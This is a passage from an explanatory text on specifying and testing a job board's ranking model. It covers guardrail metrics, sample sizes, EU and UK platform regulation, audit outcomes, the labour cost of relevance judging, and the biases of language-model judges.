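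If an expired posting appears on a page, the fault is probably in a filter or a cache, so a different ranker would show it too. For R4, a single confirmed violation is enough for a rollback if the ranker is deterministic and the previous model passes on the same pair of profiles.

### Guardrail metrics at Spotify

R5 limits how far a new model may raise the complaint rate, so the owners can test it only in a live experiment. In Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, employees of the music service Spotify explain how the company decides whether to release a change. Spotify sorts its metrics into four types, and the paper gives an example of each for a change that is meant to get people to play more music:

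| Type | Example | What the test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | Evidence of an increase |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Evidence that any fall is smaller than a set margin |
| Deterioration | Share of users whose app crashes | Evidence that things have got worse |
| Quality | Sizes of the two groups | Evidence that the experiment itself is faulty |

Spotify also checks every success and guardrail metric for deterioration, in case it moves the wrong way.

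The guardrail test is a *non-inferiority test*. It assumes that the change does unacceptable harm until the data show otherwise. For R5, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of visitors who complain under the current and the new model, and let $m$ be the margin of 0.02 percentage points. The test compares

$$H_0: p_B - p_A \geq m \qquad \text{with} \qquad H_1: p_B - p_A < m$$

and the new model passes only if the data reject $H_0$. A deterioration test starts from the opposite assumption, that the change does no harm, so an experiment with very few users will almost always pass it.

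With several metrics, the chance of a wrong decision depends on how the company combines them. If Spotify releases a change when any one of five success metrics improves, and tests each at the 5% level, a useless change has up to a 23% chance of release when the metrics are independent, so Spotify has to test each metric at a stricter level. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that guardrails don't need this correction, because a change has to pass all of them. A change that breaks one guardrail has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail's test, however many others there are.

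But more guardrails make it harder for a harmless change to pass. If each of five independent tests passes a harmless change 80% of the time, all five pass it only 33% of the time. To keep the overall figure at 80% or more, the company can cut each test's chance of wrongly blocking the change from 20% to 4%, but each group then needs about 1.9 times as many users. The job board's owners should therefore choose only a few guardrails that matter.

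The quality metric is also worth copying. Suppose the board randomly assigns 300,000 visitors to two equal groups, and the logs show 151,500 in one and 148,500 in the other. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large. The new page may be failing to load for some visitors before the program logs them, so the data would omit the people with the most reason to complain.

### R5 on a site with too few visitors

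Say 0.20% of the board's visitors currently report a misleading posting. The owners want at most a 5% chance of accepting a model that raises this rate by 0.02 points, and an 80% chance of accepting one that doesn't change it. Each group then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.002 \times 0.998}{0.0002^2} \approx 617{,}000$$

visitors, or more than 1.2 million in total. With 617,000 people in a group, about 1,234 will complain, and the margin amounts to 123 more. If the two models are equally good, chance alone will often produce a difference of 50 complaints, so a smaller experiment could not reliably distinguish no change from an increase at the margin.

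The board has perhaps 300,000 different visitors a month. With 150,000 in each group, a model that changes nothing would pass R5 only about a third of the time. A deterioration test, which accepts any model without a significant increase in complaints, would miss an increase of 0.02 points about two times in three.

Running the experiment for longer does not help much, because many of the next month's visitors will already have been counted and the engineers will want to replace the model before the experiment ends. Iqbal and colleagues report that companies have halved the length of experiments by using customers' past purchases to explain part of the variation between customers. Complaints are so rare that hardly any visitor has made one before, so the board would gain little from this method.

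The owners can replace R5 with something they are able to check:

1. They can widen the margin. A month's visitors are enough to verify a margin of about 0.04 points, a fifth of the current complaint rate. The owners should decide whether they can tolerate that increase before they look at any results.
2. They can set a ceiling on the complaint rate itself. If the true rate is 0.20%, about 57,000 visitors give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.25%. This does not reveal whether a rise comes from the new model or from a wave of fraudulent postings.
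3. They can count misleading postings instead of complaints, without a live experiment.

The third option needs the most work but probably gives the best evidence. Suppose one visitor in ten who sees a misleading posting reports it. Then 2% of visitors see one, and the margin of 0.02 points in complaints corresponds to 0.2 points in exposure. The engineers run both models on the same past searches, and assessors read only the postings that one model shows and the other doesn't. If the models differ in whether the page contains a misleading posting in 0.4% of searches, the same error limits require

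$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.004}{0.002^2} \approx 6{,}200$$

searches. The saving comes from measuring a more common event and from comparing the models on identical searches. In exchange, the owners have to assume that assessors can recognise what visitors would find misleading, and that one in ten is about the right reporting rate.

Even a large site can get a false pass if the groups affect each other. Suppose the new model favours postings that promise high pay, and employers respond by exaggerating the pay they offer. Visitors in both groups see the exaggerated postings, so complaints rise in group A too, and the difference between the groups understates the harm. Anything that hides a difference makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Applicants also compete for the same jobs, so if one group gets more of them, the other may get fewer.

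*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) studies how to choose among several candidate changes in this situation. One of its methods may abstain when the evidence is too weak. The paper measures safety as the share of *selected* candidates that break the guardrail. A share of all runs would make a method look safe just because it seldom selected anything. The job board should likewise track what share of the models it accepts for release later turn out to break a requirement.

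### Engagement as evidence of benefit

Live data can also help with validation by showing where a written requirement misses what people need. R2 counts a job as suitable if it is within 30 kilometres. If visitors often apply for care jobs 5 kilometres away but almost never for those 25 kilometres away, the limit is too generous for that trade. The owners then need to change the definition, even if every page met R2.

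However, live data mostly record engagement (clicks, visits, time on the site and purchases). Iqbal and colleagues list such measures as the usual basis for testing rankers, and add that features outside the ranker, such as page design, also affect them. A job board has an unusually clear reason to distrust these measures. If people find work after five visits with one ranker and after 12 with another, the first ranker is better but produces fewer visits, fewer searches and probably fewer applications. The worse ranker will therefore score higher in an experiment that counts any of these.

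An application is better evidence than a click because it takes more effort. But it shows only that the posting appealed to the applicant, who may have believed a false promise about pay. The owners can measure the benefit more directly by writing to applicants three months later to ask whether they found a job and still have it. Not everyone will answer, and if people who have found work are twice as likely to reply, a rate of 30% among those who reply means a true rate of about 18%. The owners can still use the replies to compare two rankers if they assigned visitors to the rankers at random and the choice of ranker doesn't affect who replies.

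### A checkable legal duty and an open one

Some requirements come from legislators, who may not have written them with testing in mind. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Poland's telecoms regulator, UKE, explains this threshold in *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*. The job board is far too small for these rules, but two of them show how differently a legal duty can be worded.

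Article 38 requires a very large platform to offer, for each of its recommender systems, at least one option that is not based on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. An auditor can check this much as the job board checks R4. She creates one account with a long history of nursing applications and another with a history of welding applications, turns profiling off in both, and requests recommendations for both at the same time and place. If the two lists differ more than lists from repeated requests to one account, the history may still be influencing the results. If they match, she should also inspect the ranker's inputs, because the accounts may share some other characteristic that it uses.

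Even this duty is open to interpretation. The auditor has to decide whether a feed of posts from accounts the user follows involves profiling, and whether an option that turns off each time the app opens satisfies the duty. A tester can then apply her decisions to any platform.

Articles 34 and 35 are much more open. A very large platform must assess the *systemic risks* that arise from its service, including its algorithms, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks in the first official report under Article 35(2) include illegal content, violations of rights, manipulation of democratic processes, and harm to minors and public health, according to the law firm ECIJA's *Report Article 35.2 DSA* (2025). The articles set no metric, threshold or population for this duty, so a recommender that shows harmful videos to 1% of teenagers might or might not comply,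 depending on what the platform could reasonably have done about it.

The duty is vague for good reason, since legislators could not have listed every harm that a recommender might cause, and a fixed list would give platforms no reason to look for others. But someone has to turn the duty into testable requirements, and at present the platforms do much of this themselves. A platform that passes its own benchmark has verified that its system meets the benchmark, but whether the benchmark protects anyone still needs to be validated.

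### What auditors have examined and concluded

Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reviewed most of the first reports, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024. It found that the audits had gaps and that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in depth, especially those from recommenders. It welcomed the disclosure in some reports of the benchmarks that platforms had set for themselves.

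Auditors also lacked a common method for the duties that are easier to check. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how they handled Article 38 and Article 27, which requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders. It concluded that, without shared standards, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines the key terms. Two platforms may therefore receive the same verdict after quite different tests.

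The social network X received one of the more critical reports. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) lists Articles 34, 35 and 38 among the duties that its first auditor, FTI Consulting, examined. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that FTI gave negative opinions on the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the European Commission was already investigating. X then chose another auditor for the second round, while most platforms kept theirs. Because platforms choose and pay their auditors, auditors have a reason to avoid harsh verdicts, though the change doesn't prove that X was looking for a gentler one.

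The auditors' verdicts on individual duties improved in the second round. According to KPMG figures in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%, and fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG is one of the auditors. But the article also reports that 19 platforms still received a negative opinion overall. Only Stripchat received a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments.

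The two results are compatible because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Google (2025) criticizes this rule in its audit response, arguing that a negative conclusion may concern only how a company documents its compliance, or a single event. Its services complied with 94% of the audited obligations in all material respects, but each still received a negative overall opinion. If a platform had 50 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each, independently of the others, it would fail at least one about 95% of the time. Readers can therefore learn little about a platform's recommender from the overall opinion, and should look up the conclusions on Articles 27, 34, 35 and 38 separately.

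According to KPMG, auditors in the second round gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, such as handling complaints. But the Commission's requests for information mainly concerned systemic risks, followed by recommender systems. Auditors may have found more faults in complaint handling because it leaves records they can check, though the figures don't confirm this.

The auditors' task also limits what their reports can establish. In the audit report that X (2025) published, the auditor undertook to judge "with reasonable assurance" whether the company's systems and processes complied with the law. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence. An auditor can find that a platform has a sound process for assessing risks without measuring how often its feed shows self-harm videos to teenagers.

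### Ofcom's codes and children's feeds

The United Kingdom's approach is more detailed. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom publishes codes that recommend specific measures. The UK government explains that a platform that follows all the relevant measures counts as having complied with the corresponding duties, but platforms can choose other measures if they show that these work equally well.

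Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* contains three measures on recommender systems. They protect every UK user whom the platform has not identified as an adult through highly effective age checks.

| Measure | What the platform should do | How a tester could check it |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Keep out of the feed anything that available information suggests may be among the most harmful kinds of content, such as material that promotes suicide | Mark test posts with the platform's own warning signals and see whether they appear |
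| E2 | Exclude other kinds of harmful content or give them "a low degree of prominence" | First agree on a position in the feed or a share of views |
| E3 | Let children reject a post, never show it to that child again, and make similar posts less likely | Reject posts from one of two matching test accounts and compare the feeds |

E1 and E2 apply to services with a medium or high risk of the content in question. E3 applies only to large services with such a risk for at least two kinds of harmful content. The part of E3 about the rejected post is as easy to test as R1, since a single reappearance is a failure. Testing the part about "similar" posts requires a definition of "similar" and a sample.

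E1 resembles a specification in Jackson's sense because it refers to information the platform has. If a harmful video carries no warning signal, the recommender can show it to a child without breaking E1. E1 therefore protects children only under the domain assumption that the available signals identify most harmful content. Under E1, platforms should find out what information they have and take proper account of it, but none of the three measures sets a sample size or an acceptable rate of failure.

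UK platforms also have to assess risks before they make significant changes to a service. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Ofcom Investigation Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026) that Ofcom has begun investigating whether one large platform assessed the risks before it launched a feature that makes content disappear after viewing. According to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*, about two-thirds of the earlier assessments that Ofcom reviewed named no one responsible for them, and many barely explained how the company knew that its safety measures worked.

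Ofcom also surveys children, which gives it evidence that doesn't come from the platforms. Ofcom (2026) reported in May that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had come across harmful content within four weeks. Of these, 35% remembered seeing some while scrolling through their feed, which is about a quarter of the whole age group. TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children and committed to no significant changes. Ofcom said it was considering independent audits and remote inspections to watch the platforms' algorithms at work.

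In November 2026, Ofcom's first statutory report on content harmful to children found no significant change in the share of children who encountered such content in the nine months after the duties took effect in July 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026). The finding is discouraging, but its cause is unclear. The measures may be too weak, the platforms may not have applied them fully, or harmful content may have increased enough to offset their benefit. The review ended before Ofcom put more pressure on the platforms in spring 2026, and it found that harmful content had decreased on some services, including YouTube and Facebook, according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*.

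The rules were still changing at the end of November 2026. On 16 November, Ofcom submitted amendments to its codes on illegal content and the protection of children, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published as *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, the package requires services to take more precautions before they recommend content to children. If Parliament approves it, it should take effect in early 2027. Ofcom has also been investigating TikTok since July, partly over whether the company can reliably tell which users are children. If TikTok wrongly classes a 13-year-old as an adult, she can be left unprotected even if its recommender correctly applies all three measures to every account marked as a child's.

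## What the work costs and how much of it can be automated

The job board's five requirements fit on one page, but people have to collect fresh evidence for them every month. The following estimate for the first year is based on the sample sizes already described and one minute to judge each posting. The other hours are rough guesses.

| Work | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 80 | 30 interviews at two hours each, and 20 hours on past complaints |
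| Writing and agreeing requirements | 60 | Several drafts, with meetings |
| Judging for R2 | 672 | 336 searches a month, ten results each |
| Judging for R3 | 4,680 | 2,340 searches a month, ten results each |
| Building and maintaining tests | 224 | 120 hours at first, then two hours a week |
| Following up alarms after retraining | 91 | 15 minutes a day |
| Records | 52 | One hour a week |

The total is 5,859 hours, or about three and a half full-time jobs. Judging takes 91% of it. Finding out what people need and writing it down takes 140 hours, or just over 2%.

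### The labour behind R3

R3 takes a lot of labor because it needs a separate sample for each occupational group. A round covers 117 searches for each of 20 groups, the fewest that let the owners vouch for every group individually. With ten results per search, that makes 23,400 judgments, which take 390 hours.

A large public evaluation needs about as many labels. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of human labels for five years of TREC's Deep Learning track, a shared task in ranking short passages of text. The 2022 collection has about 23,500 labels for 76 queries, or roughly 310 per query. TREC needs that many per query because it compares dozens of systems on the same few queries, while R3 needs many searches because each one counts only once, as a pass or a failure. But the job board would have to repeat the labeling every month.

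TREC's organisers run short of labour too. In 2025, they gave participants in another track 105 long queries. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports results from human assessors for only 22. The assessors chose the 22 they preferred, and only had time to judge the three submissions each group had marked as most important.

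The work could also take more than 390 hours. Having a second assessor judge every posting would double the time. A ranker that fails 2% of searches has only a 9% chance of completing the 117 searches for any one group without a failure. If the owners instead use R2's more lenient test for each group, which allows ten failures in 336 searches, a round takes 67,200 judgments, or 1,120 hours.

Assessors don't always need to read all ten results, though. R3 requires only one suitable posting, so they can stop when they find it. Suppose 98% of the searches pass, after 2.5 postings on average, and the assessors read all ten for the rest. They then make about 6,200 judgments in 103 hours. They also have to read the results of searches for jobs that the board doesn't have, which don't count towards the sample. If these are 8% of all searches, there will be about 200 of them, which adds 34 hours.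 Whenever a results page has no suitable posting, someone must also check whether the catalogue contains one. At 15 minutes per page, that adds 63 hours, for a total of 200 hours.

But assessors who stop early don't produce the grades engineers need to calculate nDCG. The owners can collect those grades separately on a few hundred searches. If they also run R3 every three months instead of monthly, it takes 800 hours a year, down from 4,680.

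### Why teams skip requirements

Many teams never get as far as paying for judgments. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports an early 2022 survey of 188 people in 25 countries who build systems with machine learning. Almost 17% said their projects did not document requirements at all. The most common place to record them, at 37%, was a notebook, an interactive document for writing and running code. Project leaders and data scientists usually handled the requirements, and only 11% said requirements engineers did. The researchers recruited through partner companies and social media, so these percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

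Respondents complained of unclear goals, too little time for requirements, and customers or experts who were unavailable or uninterested. When asked which tasks were hardest, 67% chose managing customers' expectations, 57% aligning requirements with data, 39% resolving conflicts, and 34% selecting metrics. Most of these tasks require talking to people outside the team. The job board's 140 hours for elicitation and writing may therefore be harder to obtain than they seem, because they have to come from employers and managers who have other work.

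The measures make these conversations difficult. One of the data scientists whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed said that customers don't understand the measures. Another gave the example of a dataset in which 10% of the entries are errors, so a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate but useless. The first interviewee had found that customers understood *lift* better, which is how many times more often a model is right than random choice. If 15% of people belong to a target group and 60% of the people the model selects do, the lift is 4. When nobody can explain such figures to the customer, data scientists end up making most of the decisions. Vogelsang and Borg think that requirements engineers should base those decisions on knowledge of the business.

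Teams also have few ready-made methods to follow. Martins, Campos and colleagues (2025) reviewed nine earlier reviews in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems* and noted that research has mostly used machine learning to help with requirements work, and has done much less to adapt that work to machine learning. Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) studied 126 papers in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?* and found that the most common challenges were specification, explainability and the gap between machine-learning engineers and end users. Both reviews repeat an estimate that 87% of AI projects never reach production, but even if that is accurate, it does not show that better requirements would have saved those projects.

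### Language models as judges

Judging takes up most of the hours, so it is the obvious task to automate. If an assessor costs £20 an hour, the 23,400 judgments for R3 cost £7,800, or 33p each. If an LLM judge processes 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each posting, including the instructions, and the provider charges £2 per million tokens, the same round costs £47, or 0.2p per judgment. These prices are assumptions, but the model is still far cheaper even if they are wrong by a factor of ten.

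The best evidence for LLM judges comes from using them to rank systems. Meng and colleagues ranked the systems in each year of the Deep Learning track by human labels and by labels from UMBRELA, a published prompt for GPT-4o. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.85 to 0.95 on one common measure, and 0.77 to 0.87 on a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant result. In the 2025 TREC track, Upadhyay and colleagues combined labels from several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaged over all queries, the models' scores ranked the systems much as the assessors' scores did, though results for single queries varied more.

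Agreement on single labels is much weaker. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. UMBRELA's κ with human assessors was 0.42 to 0.50. Participants in the 2025 track could also submit their own automatic labels on a five-point scale, and the best submissions' agreement with the assessors was only 0.30 to 0.34.

Models' wrong labels, like human assessors' mistakes, matter less for comparing two rankers than for checking a fixed limit such as R2's. In the 2025 results, the same two systems led under both the human labels and the models' labels. But if the organisers had required an nDCG of at least 0.60 over the first 30 results, 14 of the 46 submissions would have passed by the human labels and only nine by the models' labels.

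In that case the models' labels gave the systems lower scores. Other models err in the opposite direction. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections. When limited to "relevant" or "not relevant", the models rated 19% to 45% of passages too high and only 2% to 11% too low.

Errors of this kind are especially damaging for R2 and R3, because a single posting that the judge wrongly accepts turns a failed search into a pass. Qwen, the model with the best agreement on the 2019 collection, rated 20.6% of all passages too high. Since about 73% of the passages were irrelevant, it accepted roughly 28% of the irrelevant ones. If it made such errors independently on a page of ten unsuitable postings, the chance that it would reject all ten is

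$$0.72^{10} \approx 4\%$$

and it would miss 96% of failed searches. Real errors on the same page are probably related, and larger models may do better. Still, an error rate that seems tolerable for single postings can make a judge useless for whole pages.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Yu and colleagues found evidence against this approach, at least for small models. On the 2019 collection, Gemma gave its answers an average probability of 0.987 when it correctly judged a passage relevant and 0.989 when it incorrectly did so. The researchers also asked the models to choose the better of two passages, then repeated the question with the order reversed. The models chose a different passage the second time in 24% to 45% of pairs, and in about three-quarters of those pairs their confidence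 was above 0.95 both times.

Irrelevant features of the text can also affect the labels. When Yu and colleagues shortened passages without changing their meaning, the models rated them lower. On the job board, this could count against a small employer who describes a good job in three lines. Earlier researchers had found that the choice of model and the prompt can also change the labels, so *NormasTCU* (2026), which presents a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, compares several combinations of the two. The owners should therefore fix the model's version and the prompt before a test, just as they fix the sample size.

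### When the ranker and the judge are similar

A judge and a ranker both predict relevance, so they can make the same mistakes. Meng and colleagues tested this by turning eight rerankers from three families into judges. Each judge scored all eight rerankers and BM25, an older formula based on word counts. The judges tended to give the highest scores to their own reranker and others in its family. For example, the judge made from the smaller of two RankLLaMA models ranked that model first and the larger one second, and the judge made from the larger model reversed the order.

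Two of the families also rated each other above the third, whose models write out their reasoning before answering. They sometimes scored this third family barely higher than BM25. Its scores from the human labels may also be too low, because assessors had never judged many of the passages it returned. Meng and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which judges built like UMBRELA favoured search systems based on language models.

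Suppose the job board's ranker and judge are built on the same language model, and that model wrongly treats hospital cleaning as a kind of nursing. The ranker puts cleaning jobs at the top of the results for nursing searches, and the judge approves them. These errors are worse than random ones because the ranker selects the postings that the judge overrates. A judge built on another company's model may help, but that model may have learned from much of the same text. The safest check is to compare the judge's labels with human labels on pages from each ranker under test.

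All these results come from older models, and today's best models may agree more closely with people. The job board can find out by measuring how closely its judge agrees with people on its own postings.

### Correcting the judge's errors

To estimate the failure rate for R2, the owners can have the judge label many searches and the assessors check a few. They should draw one random sample from the searches that the judge marks as failures and another from those it passes. If the judge marks a share $w$ as failures, the corrected rate is

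$$\hat{p} = w\,a + (1-w)\,b$$

where $a$ is the share of marked failures that the assessors confirm, and $b$ is the share of the judge's passes that the assessors find to be failures.

The table compares two invented judges on the same ranker. Each labels 100,000 searches, and assessors check 700 of them.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the judge marks as failures | 2.0% | 4.5% |
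| Failures confirmed, out of 100 checked | 80 | 80 |
| Failures found among 600 passes | 15 | 3 |
| Corrected failure rate | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Upper limit, with about 95% confidence | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Searches that assessors would have to label for the same precision without a judge | 980 | 3,500 |

Judge A's corrected estimate is $0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.025 = 4.05\%$, about twice its uncorrected figure of 2%. After correction, the evidence is slightly too weak to show that the ranker meets the 5% limit. With judge B and the same amount of human work, the ranker passes.

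Nearly all the remaining uncertainty with judge A comes from the failures it misses. These are spread thinly among the searches it passes, and assessors can find them only by checking those searches at random. At the prices above, labelling 100,000 searches costs £2,000. Judge A saves assessors from checking about 280 searches, worth roughly £930, so it costs more than it saves. Judge B saves them from checking about 2,800, worth over £9,000.

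The correction holds only for the ranker, judge and mix of searches in the sample. A new ranker may fail in ways that the judge misses more often, so the owners have to check again with fresh labels. R3 greatly increases the number of labels needed, because the judge may be more accurate for nursing jobs than for welding jobs. With 700 human labels for each of 20 groups, the correction would need 14,000 searches, far more than the 2,340 that assessors label without a judge.

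The owners can use a model for R3 in a way that needs no correction. The model picks the posting it rates most suitable on each page, and an assessor checks it. If she finds it suitable, the search passes. If not, she reads the other nine. A person therefore decides every pass or fail, so a bad model wastes the assessor's time but doesn't change the result. If she accepts the model's choice on 95% of the 2,340 pages, she makes about 3,400 judgments in 57 hours, instead of the 103 hours needed to read each page from the top. The searches without a suitable posting still take about 97 hours, so the whole round falls from 200 hours to 154.

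### Generated requirements and tests

Language models can also draft the requirements. *iReDev* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of six agents, each a language model with a role such as interviewer, end user or reviewer. The agents share a pool of drafts, and when one adds or changes a document, others respond, for example by updating a diagram that depends on it. People confirm or correct the drafts along the way. In tests on ten software projects, Jin and colleagues report that the system produced more varied lists of user requirements and better structured specifications than earlier tools. One of their quality measures was a language model's judgment, so it may favor writing that a similar model would rate highly.

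Simulating an end user can remind the owners that people want to filter by salary, but someone has to learn from local employers that a fifth of them never close their postings. Jin and colleagues also cite a study in which language models wrote accurate specifications from clear documents but struggled when the requirements were ambiguous or inconsistent, which is when the owners most need help. Elicitation and writing take only 140 of the 5,859 hours, so automating all of it would hardly reduce the total.

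Generated tests can save more. A language model can write 1,000 rewordings of "night nurse" in a few minutes or propose metamorphic relations, and a program can run the tests without labels. People still have to review what the language model writes, which takes about 17 hours for 1,000 searches at one minute each, but engineers can reuse the good searches to test every new search model.

### The case for experiments alone

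An experienced engineer might object that the owners should spend all 5,859 hours on experiments instead. If each experiment takes 40 hours, that is enough for 146 of them. If one in ten raises the number of people who find work by 0.5%, the gains add up to nearly 8% a year. Some of these gains would come from ideas that nobody mentioned in an interview. For instance, an experiment might show that applicants get more replies when the board puts that day's postings first, because employers answer the earliest applications.

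Requirements also go out of date. In the survey by Alves and colleagues, 36% of respondents counted managing changing requirements among the hardest tasks. The job board's 30-kilometre limit makes no sense for remote work, and if more employers offer it, assessors will mark good results as failures until someone changes the definition. Testing can also slow the engineers down. According to a viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, frequent retraining leaves too little time for thorough testing, but models go stale if they are retrained infrequently.

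Finally, most ranking errors do little harm. After a failed search, most visitors will spend a few seconds typing something else, and the job board can restore yesterday's ranker in minutes. Aircraft designers, by contrast, have to prevent failures in advance because they can't try again.

This is a good argument for finding improvements by experiment, and a team that wrote a requirement for every detail of a ranking would waste its time. However, someone has to choose the experiment's success measure, and that measure can have loopholes. The Communications of the ACM article describes a robot vacuum cleaner that was meant to avoid bumping into furniture but learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the rear. A ranker that learns to maximise applications may similarly favour jobs with exaggerated pay. To know when to stop such an experiment, the engineers need to have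 set a limit on how many applicants it may mislead, and that limit is a requirement.

Experiments that measure averages also miss failures that affect few people. Suppose 4% of visitors apply for a job, and a new ranker halves that rate among welders, who are 2% of visitors. The overall rate falls from 4.00% to 3.96%. The job board would need about 3 million visitors in each group of the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, and it has 300,000 a month in total. If the engineers look at welders separately, they need only about 900 in each group, and a month's traffic provides 3,000 per group.

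R3 specifies in advance which groups to check and what counts as a failure. Without a written requirement, the engineers could still examine every trade after every experiment, but checking 20 trades would often produce false alarms even if the ranker were harmless. They would then have to decide which alarms to ignore while under pressure to release a ranker they had worked on for weeks.

### How much effort each requirement deserves

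The owners can choose the effort for each requirement by asking three questions in order:

1. **How bad is a single failure?** If it can cost someone a job, a lot of money or their legal rights, the owners should prevent it in code or test for it before every release, even if few people are at risk.
2. **Can anyone notice it and put it right?** If visitors can easily recover and the engineers can restore the old ranker, checks after release are usually enough. If the people harmed can't see the failure, the board has to look for it.
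3. **How many people does it affect?** For the remaining failures, the owners can compare the time that visitors lose with the time it takes to check.

The number of people comes last because a large number of small annoyances could otherwise outweigh serious harm to a few. The thresholds are a matter of judgment. For the job board, the rule might lead to these choices:

| Requirement | Harm from one failure | Can it be put right? | Effort |
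|---|---|---|---|
| **R1**, expired postings | An evening wasted on an application | No | A filter and tests before every release |
| **R2**, a suitable result | Usually a few seconds | Yes, by searching again | A monthly sample, at most 56 hours per assessor |
| **R3**, every occupational group | The same people fail repeatedly | Rarely, because other wordings fail too | A sample every three months, about 154 hours |
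| **R4**, first names | Possibly a lost job, and a breach of the law | No, because applicants can't see it | An automatic test before every release |
| **R5**, misleading postings | Wasted time, or money lost to fraud | Seldom | A complaint ceiling at all times, and labelled comparisons for major changes |

R1 and R4 concern the most serious failures that software can check by itself, so the most careful checking also takes little time. Engineers might need a week to build the filter and its tests, and a few days to write R4's program. R1's weak point is its assumption that employers close filled postings. Calling 100 employers a month, at five minutes each, takes about eight hours and will probably prevent more wasted applications than another week of software tests.

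For R2, one extra percentage point of failures means 30,000 more failed searches a month. If each one wastes 20 seconds, visitors lose 167 hours a month in total, so a check that takes 56 hours is reasonable. A board with a tenth of the traffic could test every three months instead, because its visitors would lose only 17 hours a month. The second question justifies more work on R3 than this calculation does, because a welder whose searches keep failing can't fix the problem by rewording them and will probably leave without complaining.

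R5 is the hardest requirement to fit into the budget. The comparison needs about 6,200 searches, far smaller than a live experiment with over a million visitors. But if the two models differ by one posting per page, assessors have two postings to judge for each search, which comes to 12,400 judgments, or 207 hours. The owners can't do that for every nightly retraining, but they could do it twice a year, when the engineers change the model's design, and rely on the complaint ceiling in between. Because fraud can do serious harm, they should also use some of the saved hours to verify new employers before their postings appear.

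The order of suitable jobs on a page doesn't need its own requirement. If a nurse sees the second-best job above the best one, she loses a few seconds and can still apply for either. Engineers can use experiments to choose the order, as long as each new ranker stays within the limits in R1 to R5.
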